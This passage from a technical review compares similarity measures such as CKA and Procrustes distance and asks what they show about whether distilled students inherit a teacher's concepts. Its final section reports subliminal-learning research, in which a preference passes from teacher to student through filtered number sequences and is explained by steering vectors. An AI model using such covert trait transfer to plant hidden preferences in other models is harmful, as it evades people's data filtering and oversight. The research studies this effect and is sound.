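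[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [|m|^2 / (average squared length of an activation vector)] × √PR.

As the shift grows, the copy's scaled Gram matrix comes to depend only on which points have moved. It approaches zz^T, where z is the label "moved" or "not moved", and CKA approaches z^T K z, the strength of that label in the original. A single extreme outlier can make two otherwise identical representations look unrelated. For one ordinary point among 1,000, with an effective dimension of 20, the limit is about 0.0045, which is also the chance level for such a comparison.

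The shift doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues also prove that moving a whole class away from another can lower CKA to the limit given by the formula while leaving the separating boundary and its margins exactly as they were, so the same linear classifier still works. In experiments, they also optimised trained networks to have high or low CKA values without substantially changing what the networks did.

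Neighbour-based scores are less sensitive to changes in the distance between clusters. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) moved two clusters of points further apart and compared the result with the original. Gaussian CKA fell as the distance grew, even with a smaller bandwidth. Versions of CKA restricted to each point's nearest neighbours settled at a higher, constant value, because moving the clusters does not change the neighbourhoods within them. These versions are robust because they ignore the distances between clusters. For the same reason, neighbour overlap cannot put a limit on how much of a concept has been lost.

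### Experiments on trained networks and neural recordings

In 2021, Ding and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence that CKA can stay high while information disappears. They deleted principal components from BERT's representations, and CKA fell only slowly. After a deletion, CKA equals the square root of the remaining components' share of the sum of the squared variances. Squaring makes the share of low-variance components very small, so deleting them barely changes CKA. However, the probe's sentiment predictions evidently depended partly on those components.

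Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark, with 30,480 examples, to replace intuition about which changes should matter. For each set of networks, they chose a reference network, usually the most accurate one, and measured how far every other network differed from it, both in representation and in some function such as probe accuracy. A good measure should rank the networks in roughly the same order as the functional differences do. CKA and the CCA measures did poorly on the tests involving layer depth and deleted components, and Procrustes distance did consistently well. Some measures could also predict differences in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, but on one set of networks no measure did so better than chance.

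Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested how high a similarity score could go without the information a task requires. For each of five experiments that recorded from monkeys' brains, they started with a table of random numbers the same size as the recordings. They adjusted the numbers step by step to raise their similarity to the recordings, and checked along the way how well a classifier could read the task variables from the numbers.

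In one experiment, monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Data optimised to match the recordings under CKA scored close to 1, but a classifier identified which of the two the monkey was attending to less accurately from these data than from the recordings. What counted as a good score also depended on the measure and the experiment. In another experiment with moving dots, the score at which the optimised data held most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 for some measures to almost 1 for others. For angular Procrustes similarity, a score derived from Procrustes distance, this took about 0.5 in that experiment but more than 0.8 in the attention experiment.

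Cloos and colleagues traced the result to how the measures weight principal components. If noise of equal variance replaces a single component, CKA falls by roughly that component's share of the sum of the squared variances. Normalised Bures similarity, the cosine of the Procrustes angle, falls by roughly the component's share of the sum of the variances. In a layer with two components that hold 90 and 10 per cent of the variance, replacing the smaller one with noise lowers CKA to 0.81/0.82, or 0.99, but lowers the Bures similarity to 0.90. In the six-bird example, CKA is 0.99999 and the Bures similarity is 0.998, so the Bures similarity also stays high, though it falls by more than 200 times as much.

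These data may not reflect ordinary training, because they came from an optimiser set up only to raise the score. Cloos and colleagues say that they could not fully separate the behaviour of the measure from that of the optimiser. This limitation matters less for distillation methods that use CKA as a training loss, since they also train the student to raise the score.

Concept erasure, which tries to remove a chosen concept from a model's activations, gives a more direct test. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that erasure can leave most of the global structure in place, as measured by CKA, while substantially degrading the information needed to classify the groups on which the model does worst. Conversely, one of the paper's own methods lowered CKA to 0.62 on a set of bird photographs and 0.81 on a set of online comments,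 yet accuracy on the worst-performing groups remained strong.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026), a critique from neuroscience, goes further. The researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, and for half of them added a loss that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. The table compares 20 networks of each kind, with similarity measured against ordinary networks.

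| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant. The difference is large in the fourth row, which compares the networks by treating each unit as a point placed according to the inputs it responds to. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the standard scores cannot show whether two networks share the same internal circuits.

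Part of this result follows from rotation invariance, since whether individual units specialise depends on the choice of axes. Specialisation matters for a claim about a particular unit or circuit, but not for a claim that some direction in the student encodes crest colour. The difference on blurred digits is small, but it is a difference in behaviour, and it appeared on inputs unlike those the networks had been trained to recognise.

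### The reply: geometry does track decoding on average

The scores are still informative. The theorem of Harvey and colleagues shows that a high CKA implies that the two models' readouts agree on average over random labellings. They also prove that if the Procrustes distance, a stricter measure, is small between suitably normalised activations, the average difference between readouts must be small too. The converse can fail when the differences between the models are spread over many dimensions. Cloos and colleagues found the same asymmetry between the measures themselves. In their recordings, a high Procrustes similarity forced CKA to be high, but not the other way round.

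Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give the strongest version of the reply in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They call two representations similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other contains. Any property that is a function of the input is then equally available from both, so representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity on every such task. It is not necessary, because two models can agree on a task while discarding different irrelevant details. But their definition requires perfect equivalence. The student in the example with 101 directions doesn't meet it, despite a CKA of 0.995, because its representation lacks information about the input that the teacher's contains.

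Evidence from real models is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi discuss a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which CKA and RSA predicted behavioural similarity better than linear regression did. They note that many of the networks in the study had random filters and performed poorly, and predict that regression would do better among networks that perform well, but no one has yet tested this. Linear regression also has a weakness, because in the deep linear networks of *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), how well one hidden layer predicted another depended mainly on the type of solution each network had found, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. The choice of task matters even for an average. *GULP* reports preliminary experiments in which its distance was worse at predicting how models would generalise on logistic regression tasks than on linear regression tasks.

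Estimating an overall score from more data does not show what happened to a single concept. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study the distance between two models' centred Gram matrices without scaling them to norm 1. They show that the square of this distance has an unbiased estimator, which CKA does not, and that the estimation error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and recorded units grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input space. A researcher can therefore measure overall similarity accurately even for inputs as complex as photographs. But the measure is still an average over tasks, and in the case of 101 directions even a perfect estimate would not show which concept had disappeared, or whether one had disappeared or many had changed slightly.

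An average is most useful when nobody knows in advance which properties matter, for example when choosing which of several students to examine more closely. A researcher who has labels for crest colour can calculate z^T K z and z^T L z directly, or train a probe on each model, without inferring the answer from CKA. The bound is mainly useful for concepts without labels, and even then it gives a guarantee only for the few that dominate the teacher's activations.

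## What distillation experiments show about similarity and concepts

Distillation usually trains a student on its teacher's outputs, so what the student learns depends on how tightly those outputs constrain the teacher's internal representation. If two models have identical outputs, and their final layers meet a condition on how fully they use their units, those layers differ only by an invertible linear map, so a linear probe can read the same concepts from both. This guarantee fails when the outputs are only close in KL divergence, the usual distillation loss. In experiments, students trained to match logits mostly kept concepts that students trained with KL divergence lost.

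### What identical outputs guarantee

Let f(x) be the final layer's activations on input x, with m units, and let g(y) be the output weights for answer y. The logit for y is f(x) · g(y), as in many classifiers and most language models. In the ratio of two answers' probabilities the softmax denominator cancels, so for any reference answer y_0,

log p(y|x) − log p(y_0|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y_0)).

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities on every input. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so the right-hand sides must also agree. Choose m answers and put their weight differences g(y) − g(y_0) into the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences into L′. This gives L^T f(x) = L′^T f′(x), and if L is invertible,

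f(x) = (L^T)^(−1) L′^T f′(x).

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. This result is called linear identifiability. It relies on a diversity condition, which requires both the activations and the weight differences to span all m dimensions, so there must be more classes than units. A classifier with two classes and ten units violates the condition because its outputs depend on only one direction, and two such classifiers could store entirely different things in the other nine. Language models easily have enough classes, which are their tokens. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has far fewer units in its final layer.

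The map need not be a rotation, so two models with identical outputs can have a low CKA even though their mean canonical correlation (mean CCA) is 1.

### Why closeness in KL divergence is not enough

A student never matches its teacher exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their final layers remain far from any linear relation. The proof constructs such a pair:

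1. In the first model, all the weight vectors g(y) have the same length but point in different directions. Each input's activations point most nearly towards the weight vector of its predicted class.
2. The second model shuffles the directions among the classes and moves each class's cluster of activations along with its weight vector. Every input keeps its predicted class, but classes that were neighbours may now be far apart.
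3. Lengthening all the weight vectors makes both models more certain of the same answers, so the KL divergence approaches 0. The activations have not moved, so the best linear fit between the two layers is as poor as before.

The loss can be small even when the student and teacher rank the wrong answers differently. Suppose a teacher gives three bird species probabilities of 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and a student swaps the last two. The teacher gives the second species 19 times the probability of the third, and the student does the reverse, but the KL divergence is only 0.0053. The squared distance between their logits is 17. Doubling every logit in both models lowers the KL divergence to 0.00002 and raises the squared distance to 69.

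The same construction applies to models trained separately on labelled data. If each input has one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have very different final layers. Nielsen and colleagues found trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with similar accuracy but dissimilar representations, apparently for this reason.

The theorem shows that a small KL divergence alone is not enough to infer a shared representation, but it does not show that representations usually differ when the divergence is small. In the same paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations. Other researchers have observed nearly linear relations between models trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and the early phase of training may partly explain this.

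### Logit distance and the concept theorem

In their 2026 paper on distillation, Nielsen and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a distance between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they first subtract the mean over all answers. Writing u(x) and u′(x) for the two models' centred logits, the squared logit distance is

d^2 = average over inputs of ||u(x) − u′(x)||^2.

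An error in the logit of a very unlikely answer counts as much here as an error in the logit of the likeliest one.

The squared logit distance d^2 is always at least twice the KL divergence. If neither model gives any answer a probability below τ, d^2 is also at most 4(log τ)^2/τ times the KL divergence, but this upper bound is very loose. With τ = 0.001 the factor is about 191,000, so for a KL divergence of 0.01 the bound allows a squared logit distance of 1,900. Apart from the logarithmic factor, the bound's dependence on τ cannot be improved. With 50,000 possible tokens, τ cannot exceed 0.00002, and in practice it is much smaller.

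A small logit distance does guarantee similar final layers. For layers of equal width,

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d^2/(mμ),

where μ is the smallest of the m variances of the teacher's logits along their principal components. With ten units and μ = 2, a squared logit distance of 2 guarantees a mean CCA of at least 0.9. But it is also just large enough for the student to lose the teacher's weakest direction completely, along with any concept that depends on it. The proof weights the loss of each direction by how much that direction moves the logits, so the directions with least influence on the outputs are the cheapest to lose.

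A second theorem applies to a single named concept. It assumes that a linear probe on the teacher gives the concept's probabilities exactly, which is the ideal case of linear encoding. The output weights span the layer, so the probe's weights are linear combinations of them, and the probe's scores are linear combinations of the teacher's logits. If the matrix A contains the coefficients, the scores are A^T u(x) plus constant offsets. Applying A to the student's logits gives A^T u′(x), which is a linear probe on the student's final layer.

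The two sets of scores differ by at most ||A|| times the difference in logits, where ||A|| is the largest factor by which A^T can lengthen a vector. The KL divergence between two softmax outputs is at most half the squared distance between their scores. The best probe on the student therefore satisfies

KL divergence from the concept's true probabilities ≤ ½ ||A||^2 d^2.

This bound concerns what a probe can recover, whereas the bound from CKA limits only a concept's strength. Its guarantee is weaker for concepts that lie along directions that barely affect the teacher's class logits. If crest colour is such a concept, A has to amplify small differences between logits, so ||A|| is large and the bound is loose.

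### The bird experiment

Nielsen and colleagues tested these predictions in the experiment described earlier, in which KL-trained students learned bird species but almost none of the birds' attributes. The pictures came from SUB, a set of about 38,400 generated images, each with one deliberately altered attribute, such as breast colour or beak shape. The pretrained vision model DINOv2 turned each picture into 768 numbers. A small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units then mapped these numbers to a ten-unit layer, which produced the 33 species logits.

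The teachers learned from both the species labels and the attribute labels. The students had the same architecture and learned only from the teacher's outputs for the species. One group minimised the KL divergence, another the squared logit distance, and a third the sum of absolute differences between logits, which makes training more stable. There were five teachers, each with five students per loss. Linear classifiers were then trained to predict the attributes from the ten units.

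| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | KL divergence from teacher | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 373 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Student, squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 32 |

Unlike the KL-trained students, the logit-trained students kept most of the linearly readable information about the attributes, though their training used no attribute labels. This is possible because 33 logits computed from ten units determine the activations of all ten, including any direction that carries an attribute.

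The three groups of students had the same architecture, pictures and teachers, and differed only in the loss, so the gap of about 70 points in attribute accuracy must come from how each loss tied the student to its teacher. This comparison is better evidence of a concept's origin than any similarity score measured on a finished student.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect the theory describes. The KL-trained students also had a higher KL divergence from their teachers on the test pictures, even though they were trained to minimise it. Some of their loss of attributes may therefore come from matching outputs less well in general, and not only from the freedom that a small KL divergence leaves in the representations.

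A second experiment, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, is closer to a fair comparison. The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the students were smaller ResNet-18 networks, all with a final layer of 50 units. The KL-trained students had a slightly lower KL divergence from the teacher than the logit-trained ones (1.29 against 1.32 and 1.33), but their mean CCA was only 0.52, compared with about 0.76 for the logit-trained students, so a difference in KL divergence cannot explain the lower similarity. However, this experiment did not measure concepts, and none of the students matched their teachers' outputs closely.

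### Why a mean CCA of 0.99 left a gap

The most important result for interpreting similarity scores is that the successful students had a mean CCA of 0.99 with the teacher, but their attribute accuracy was still 17 to 20 points lower than the teacher's.

One possible reason is that attributes account for little of the variance in each direction. If all ten canonical correlations were 0.993, the average measured for the students trained on absolute differences, the part of the student's activations unrelated to the teacher's would have a standard deviation about 12 per cent of the total. Suppose that red-crested and blue-crested birds of one species differ in the teacher by 20 per cent of a standard deviation along one direction, and that nothing else varies within the species. A probe for crest colour in that species would make no mistakes on the teacher. The same probe would be right only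 about 80 per cent of the time on the student, if the unrelated part is normally distributed.

An experiment with narrower students supports the same conclusion. Nielsen and colleagues varied the width of the student's final layer from two to ten units and compared each student with the part of the teacher's representation it matched best. The logit-trained students had a high mean CCA at every width, but their attribute accuracy rose considerably as the layer widened. A narrow student can therefore match a few of the teacher's directions almost perfectly and still lack those needed for many attributes. KL-trained students reached their teacher's species accuracy with only three units, and extra units barely improved their attribute accuracy.

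The concept theorem also does not explain the logit-trained students' accuracy of 0.72 to 0.75, which is an experimental finding. At a logit distance of 34, half the squared distance is 578. A probe that gives all 33 attributes equal probability has a KL divergence of at most log 33, or 3.5, so the theorem's bound is lower than that only if ||A|| is below about 0.08. The theorem does give a valid reason to reduce logit distance.

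These results are limited in other ways. The theory covers only the final layer, and most of it assumes that teacher and student have layers of equal width. The trained networks were small image models, and on SUB the teacher had learned the attributes from labels. A concept that a teacher learns only as a by-product of another task might be less prominent and harder to pass on. Logit matching also makes the student copy the teacher's scores for unlikely answers, even when those scores are mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work.

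### Restoring the geometry without the function

Two models can also have highly similar representations but completely different outputs. Nielsen and colleagues give an example with five classes and two units. The second model's activations are the first model's rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise, and its output weights are the first model's rotated 45 degrees clockwise. The mean CCA between the models is 1 for both activations and output weights. Linear CKA between the activations is also 1, since they differ only by a rotation. But the second model gives label 2 to inputs that the first model gives label 1, because its activations and weights are rotated in opposite directions.

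Han argues in a preprint that the same problem occurs in language models. Han took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 decoder layers, and replaced the weights of some of the middle layers with random values, leaving at least the first two and last two layers intact. To repair this damaged student, Han trained it in one condition to match the original model's internal geometry, without using the original's outputs, and in another to match the original's output probabilities, without using its internal activations.

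| Training target | CKA with the original | Perplexity relative to the original | Agreement on the likeliest next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal geometry | about 0.99 in each layer | 100 to 10,000 times as high | near 0 |
| Output probabilities | no better than with the other target | 1.01 times as high | 0.98 |

The geometry recovered but the predictions did not. When the predictions did recover, the geometry did not improve. Han attributes this to mismatched coordinates, as in the model with every decoder layer re-initialised.

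The experiment shows that a student can have a high CKA with its teacher and still predict poorly, but not that rotation is the cause. A student could also reach a CKA of 0.99 after losing many low-variance directions, which the later layers may need. Han rejects this alternative partly because a second loss, the squared distance between normalised Gram matrices, is also unaffected by rotation. But that loss is exactly 2(1 − CKA), so it cannot serve as an independent check. A more direct test would insert the best-fitting rotation between the repaired layers and the later layers, and see whether the predictions recover.

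The geometry loss compared activations only at the last token of each text, while the successful output loss covered every token. When Han restricted the output loss to the last token, it failed too, and perplexity remained more than 700 times as high as the original model's. Some of the contrast in the table may therefore come from which tokens each loss covered.

Han's results are compatible with those of the bird experiment because the two experiments measured different things. Han restored the language model with the KL divergence, which Han calls logit distillation, and measured perplexity and agreement on the next token. Both measures depend only on the outputs, and mostly on likely answers, which the KL divergence preserves well. The bird experiment measured attributes that the species predictions hardly needed. Han's student also kept some of the original model's layers unchanged,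 so it had a large part of the original representation from the start.

Similarity predicts function to some extent when two models share coordinates. In a further experiment, Han transplanted blocks of layers from altered copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B into the intact model, and counted a transplant as successful if perplexity less than doubled. Of 135 transplants, 64 per cent succeeded. When each success was compared with each failure, the success had the higher CKA at the boundary in 79 per cent of pairs. But transplants close to the output failed even when CKA was about 1.00, because the last layers turn small mismatches into large changes in the output.

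### Training a student to preserve concepts

If a student can miss a concept while matching its teacher's outputs or overall geometry, a more direct approach is to include concepts in the training loss. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (October 2026) does this with two kinds of score.

The first score is recoverability, which measures how much a probe improves on the best constant guess. For a concept present in half the inputs, the best constant guess has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If a probe has a loss of 0.20, the recoverability is 0.49, or 0.71 as a fraction of the constant guess's loss.

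The second score measures how much two concepts depend on shared information. Calculating it involves erasing one concept from the activations with LEACE and measuring the fraction of the other concept's recoverability that is lost. Repeating this with the concepts swapped and averaging the two fractions gives a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying that average by the smaller of the two recoverabilities gives the interaction, on the same scale as recoverability. For example, if crest colour has a recoverability of 0.6, body size has 0.8, and the average is 0.5, their interaction is 0.3.

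Each concept then becomes a point whose two coordinates are its recoverability and the level of interaction at which it merges with a group containing a more recoverable concept. The loss compares the teacher's points with the student's using a Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. A linear probe can undo any invertible linear map, so a student can do well on this loss without sharing the teacher's coordinate system.

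Training students this way on CIFAR-100 improved concept recoverability by up to 5.54, while their classification accuracy improved or remained competitive. Recoverability also improved for concepts that the loss did not include. These gains are more informative, because a concept in the loss should become easier to recover. But a concept left out of the loss may improve only because it correlates with one that was included. If the loss included "has wings", for example, "can fly" might become easier to recover without any separate transfer from the teacher.

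Recoverability also shows only whether a concept is present. The student's direction for crest colour could relate to its other concepts quite differently than the teacher's does, and the interaction scores would capture only part of that difference. A standard Wasserstein distance also pairs points by position, whether or not they represent the same concept, so finding out which concepts the student has gained requires probing each one separately.

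### Similarity measures as training losses

Some distillation methods train the student directly on CKA, Procrustes distance or another comparison of its activations with the teacher's. Han recommends adding such a loss to output matching when later modules need to use the student's internal representation. This may well improve the student, but a high score on the same measure afterwards is weak evidence that the student inherited the teacher's concepts, because it was trained to raise that score. Han's repaired models reached high scores even though their predictions remained useless.

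Checking a student with a second similarity measure helps only if that measure is sufficiently independent of the training loss. Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes similarity forced CKA to be high, so CKA adds little as a check on a student trained with a Procrustes loss. The mean CCA of 0.99 in the bird experiment has a similar weakness, because reducing the logit distance raises the guaranteed minimum for mean CCA. The attribute accuracy is more informative because the students' loss didn't use attribute labels.

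A rotation cannot match the coordinates of a teacher and student with different widths, so researchers often train a map from the student's layer to the teacher's and compute the loss on the mapped activations. Han advises keeping this map simple, preferably linear. A deep network could construct the teacher's features from a student that does not represent them in any usable form, and a close match would then measure the capacity of the map. Even a linear map can amplify a direction that is almost absent from the student, so probes for crest colour should use the student's own activations, without the map.

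## Tests that can support a claim of inheritance

Each part of an inheritance claim (presence, correspondence, use and origin) needs its own test. These tests, unlike an overall similarity score, use something specific to the concept, such as its labels, its direction in the activations or a behaviour that depends on it. Each test also needs a comparison, because a student can pass for reasons unrelated to the teacher.

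### Presence: a probe with control labels

If a linear probe on the student accurately identifies crest colour in new pictures, the student's activations may encode crest colour. But cardinals have red crests and blue jays have blue ones, so the probe could instead have learned to identify the species and assign a colour to each.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. For a part-of-speech probe, they gave each word the same random tag wherever it appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. According to *Understanding AI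 from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe relied on the property itself or on spurious features.

For the birds, the control gives each species a random crest colour. If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real colours and 93 per cent on the random ones, recognising species could explain almost all of its success. The random colours have to be assigned by species. If they were drawn separately for each picture, no probe could predict them for new pictures, and the control score would always be about 50 per cent.

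*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike the real task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74 per cent on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. Activations usually identify the word, and a fixed random tag depends only on the word.

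*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. The method measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score. A simpler control for crest colour is to test the probe on species missing from its training pictures.

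The bird experiment on the SUB pictures includes a check of this kind. The KL-trained students recognised most species but almost no attributes, so knowing a bird's species helps very little in identifying its attribute.

### Correspondence: carrying the teacher's probe across

A new probe trained on the student can't show whether the student encodes crest colour as the teacher does, because training finds a new direction for each concept separately. A stricter test uses the teacher's probe. The procedure below follows from the algebra of Procrustes alignment but is not an established benchmark.

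1. Run both models on a set of alignment inputs, chosen without using the crest labels. Subtract each model's mean activation, which gives X for the teacher and Y for the student.
2. Find the rotation R that brings YR closest to X, as for Procrustes distance.
3. Train a probe for crest colour on the teacher, with weights w and offset b.
4. For new pictures with crest labels, subtract the student's mean from its activation y and compute yRw + b. If the two models differ in overall scale, first multiply y by the sum of the singular values of Y^T X divided by ||Y||_F^2.
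5. Compare the accuracy with that of the same probe on the teacher and that of a new probe trained on the student.

In the first bird example, step 2 recovers the 53-degree rotation, and the teacher's weights of 1 and 0 become 0.6 and 0.8, the weights the rotated network needs.

A probe carried over from the teacher can fail where a new probe trained on the student succeeds. Suppose the teacher represents a red crest as a small step along its direction for red beaks, but the student represents it as a small step along its direction for large bodies. Beak colour and body size account for most of the variance, so the fitted rotation aligns each of these directions in the teacher with its counterpart in the student. The teacher's crest probe then measures the student's beak direction, and gives birds with the same beak colour and body size the same label whatever their crests. The student still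 represents crest colour, but its relation to other properties has changed.

The choice of alignment inputs is the main weakness of this test. After centring, n inputs span at most n − 1 directions, so a layer with 896 units needs at least 897 inputs to fix the rotation. The inputs must also vary along the direction that carries crest colour. If none of the pictures shows a crest, that direction may be constant in both models, and the rotation could pair it with any other constant direction. The alignment inputs should therefore include some birds with crests, but they should still be independent of the crest labels.

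Even with good inputs, high-variance directions dominate the fit, so a probe for a low-variance concept may fail to transfer only because the rotation is inaccurate there. One can check this by testing whether probes for other concepts of similar variance transfer. A general linear map would fit better than a rotation, but it can usually match any two models exactly when there are no more inputs than units.

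Success has its limits too. Two models trained separately on similar data might also pass, so this test can't establish origin.

### Use: changing the concept direction

A researcher can test whether a model relies on a concept by changing the activations along the concept's direction and measuring the effect on behaviour. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, removing the concept replaces an activation h with h − (h · u)u, and adding it replaces h with h + αu, where α sets the strength. In the first bird example, the next unit gives bird A a value of 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. Removing the crest direction sets unit 1 to 0 and lowers this value to 1.

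Adding a direction shows that the model can respond to it, but the model may never use it in ordinary operation. Removing the direction shows whether the model relies on it, unless the model can fall back on a second copy of the information, in which case the concept can look unused when it isn't.

Both interventions can also do unrelated damage. Setting a component to 0 may produce activations that never occur in practice, so replacing it with its average or with its value in another model is often better. Changing a random direction by the same amount shows how much any disturbance of that size affects behaviour. Researchers should also measure behaviours that should not change, since other concepts may share part of the direction.

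### Origin: comparison students

The test for origin repeats the other tests on two comparison students. The first is the same student before distillation. If it already passes, the teacher can't be the source of the concept. The second is a student distilled in the same way from a teacher that lacks the concept. Any further training can change a model, so without this second comparison, an improvement after distillation may have nothing to do with the teacher having the concept.

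The evidence is weaker if the two teachers differ in other ways, such as accuracy or writing style, because these differences could produce the gap between their students. In the safest design, both teachers are built from one model, and both groups of students get the same inputs and training procedure. Each teacher also has several students, since results can vary widely between runs.

### A preference passed on through number sequences

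Research on subliminal learning comes close to running all of these tests on a single trait. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied the best-known case, which works as follows:

1. The teacher is an ordinary language model with an added instruction, called a system prompt, to love cats.
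2. The teacher writes thousands of number sequences, and the researchers discard any that might refer to cats.
3. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, and trains on 10,000 of these sequences. The training method, LoRA, adds small low-rank updates to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed.
4. The student answers 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is.

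With Qwen2.5-7B, students named cats in an average of 68 per cent of their answers, up from 2 per cent before training. Results varied widely between runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval across six students was 49 to 86 per cent.

Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations, carries most of this preference. They define one vector for the teacher and one for the student. Let h(s, x) be the activation of the original model on number prompt x with system prompt s, and h′(s, x) the activation of the trained student. Then

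v_teacher = average over x of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average over x of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)].

The first vector is the average change caused by the instruction, and the second is the average change caused by training on the numbers. If the student has learned to imitate the effect of the instruction, the two should point in similar directions.

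For every trait tested, the cosine between the student's vector and v_teacher rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1, which is the right baseline to use instead of 0. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries, the width of this model, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so even neutral training moves the student slightly along v_teacher. A likely reason is that the vectors for different traits share a component, since they all come from number prompts. Blank and colleagues therefore also subtracted the average vector over all traits. After this subtraction, each student's vector still had a high cosine with its own teacher's vector, and usually a cosine near 0 with other teachers' vectors.

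The cosine is evidence of correspondence. For evidence of use and origin, Blank and colleagues intervened at both ends of the process.

| Model changed | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, while writing numbers | Remove v_teacher but keep the cat prompt | Students trained on the numbers acquire almost none of the preference |
| Original model, while writing numbers | Add v_teacher without the cat prompt | Students trained on the numbers acquire the preference |
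| Student, while answering | Restore the component along v_student to its value before training | More than half of the preference disappears |
| Original model, while answering | Add v_student | The preference rises significantly without any training |

The interventions on the teacher are especially good evidence of origin because they change one direction in the teacher and leave the rest of the procedure alone. The interventions on the student show that it uses the direction, but that the direction doesn't account for all of its preference. Adding v_student to the original Qwen model didn't fully reproduce the trained student's preference, and removing v_student from the trained student didn't fully eliminate it.

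The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how often the original model named an animal when they added v_teacher and how often a trained student named it. For four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector had no effect on the original model's answers, and the corresponding students acquired no preference. Peacocks were a partial exception, with a strong vector but no transfer until training was extended from two passes through the data to ten.

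Steering too strongly can make this kind of test meaningless. Blank and colleagues found that a strongly steered model could name the animal even when asked for its least favourite. When they repeated the test on two other models, they counted only steering strengths at which this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

### Why transfer fails between model families

The preference did not transfer when teacher and student came from different model families. The table shows how often students named the target animal, with the rate before training in brackets.

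| Teacher and student | Cat (%) | Dog (%) | Tiger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teacher, Qwen student | 1.2 (2.0) | 5.2 (10.1) | 2.6 (8.4) |
| Qwen teacher, OLMo student | 1.7 (1.5) | 13.2 (11.9) | 6.2 (11.3) |

It also did not transfer between different sizes of Qwen2.5. Students of other sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points when trained on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers. Students the same size as the teacher changed by +65.7 points.

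Blank and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of a steering vector. Adding a cat vector makes a model more likely to write about cats and also has arbitrary side effects, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. Filtering removes the first effect from the training data, leaving only the side effects. If the teacher and student are the same model, learning the cat vector is a good way to reproduce these side effects. A different model's cat vector has different side effects, so learning it doesn't help predict the numbers.

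If the student were a rotated copy of the teacher's original model, the rotated cat vector would have exactly the same side effects. This failure therefore suggests that the models differ in more than their coordinates.

### When a rotation-sensitive cosine is valid

The cosine between v_teacher and v_student is a valid measure here because the two models start from the same weights and so share coordinates. The teacher is the original model with a different prompt, and the student differs from the original only by a low-rank update. Because the cosine is not rotation-invariant, it would be meaningless for two separately trained networks.

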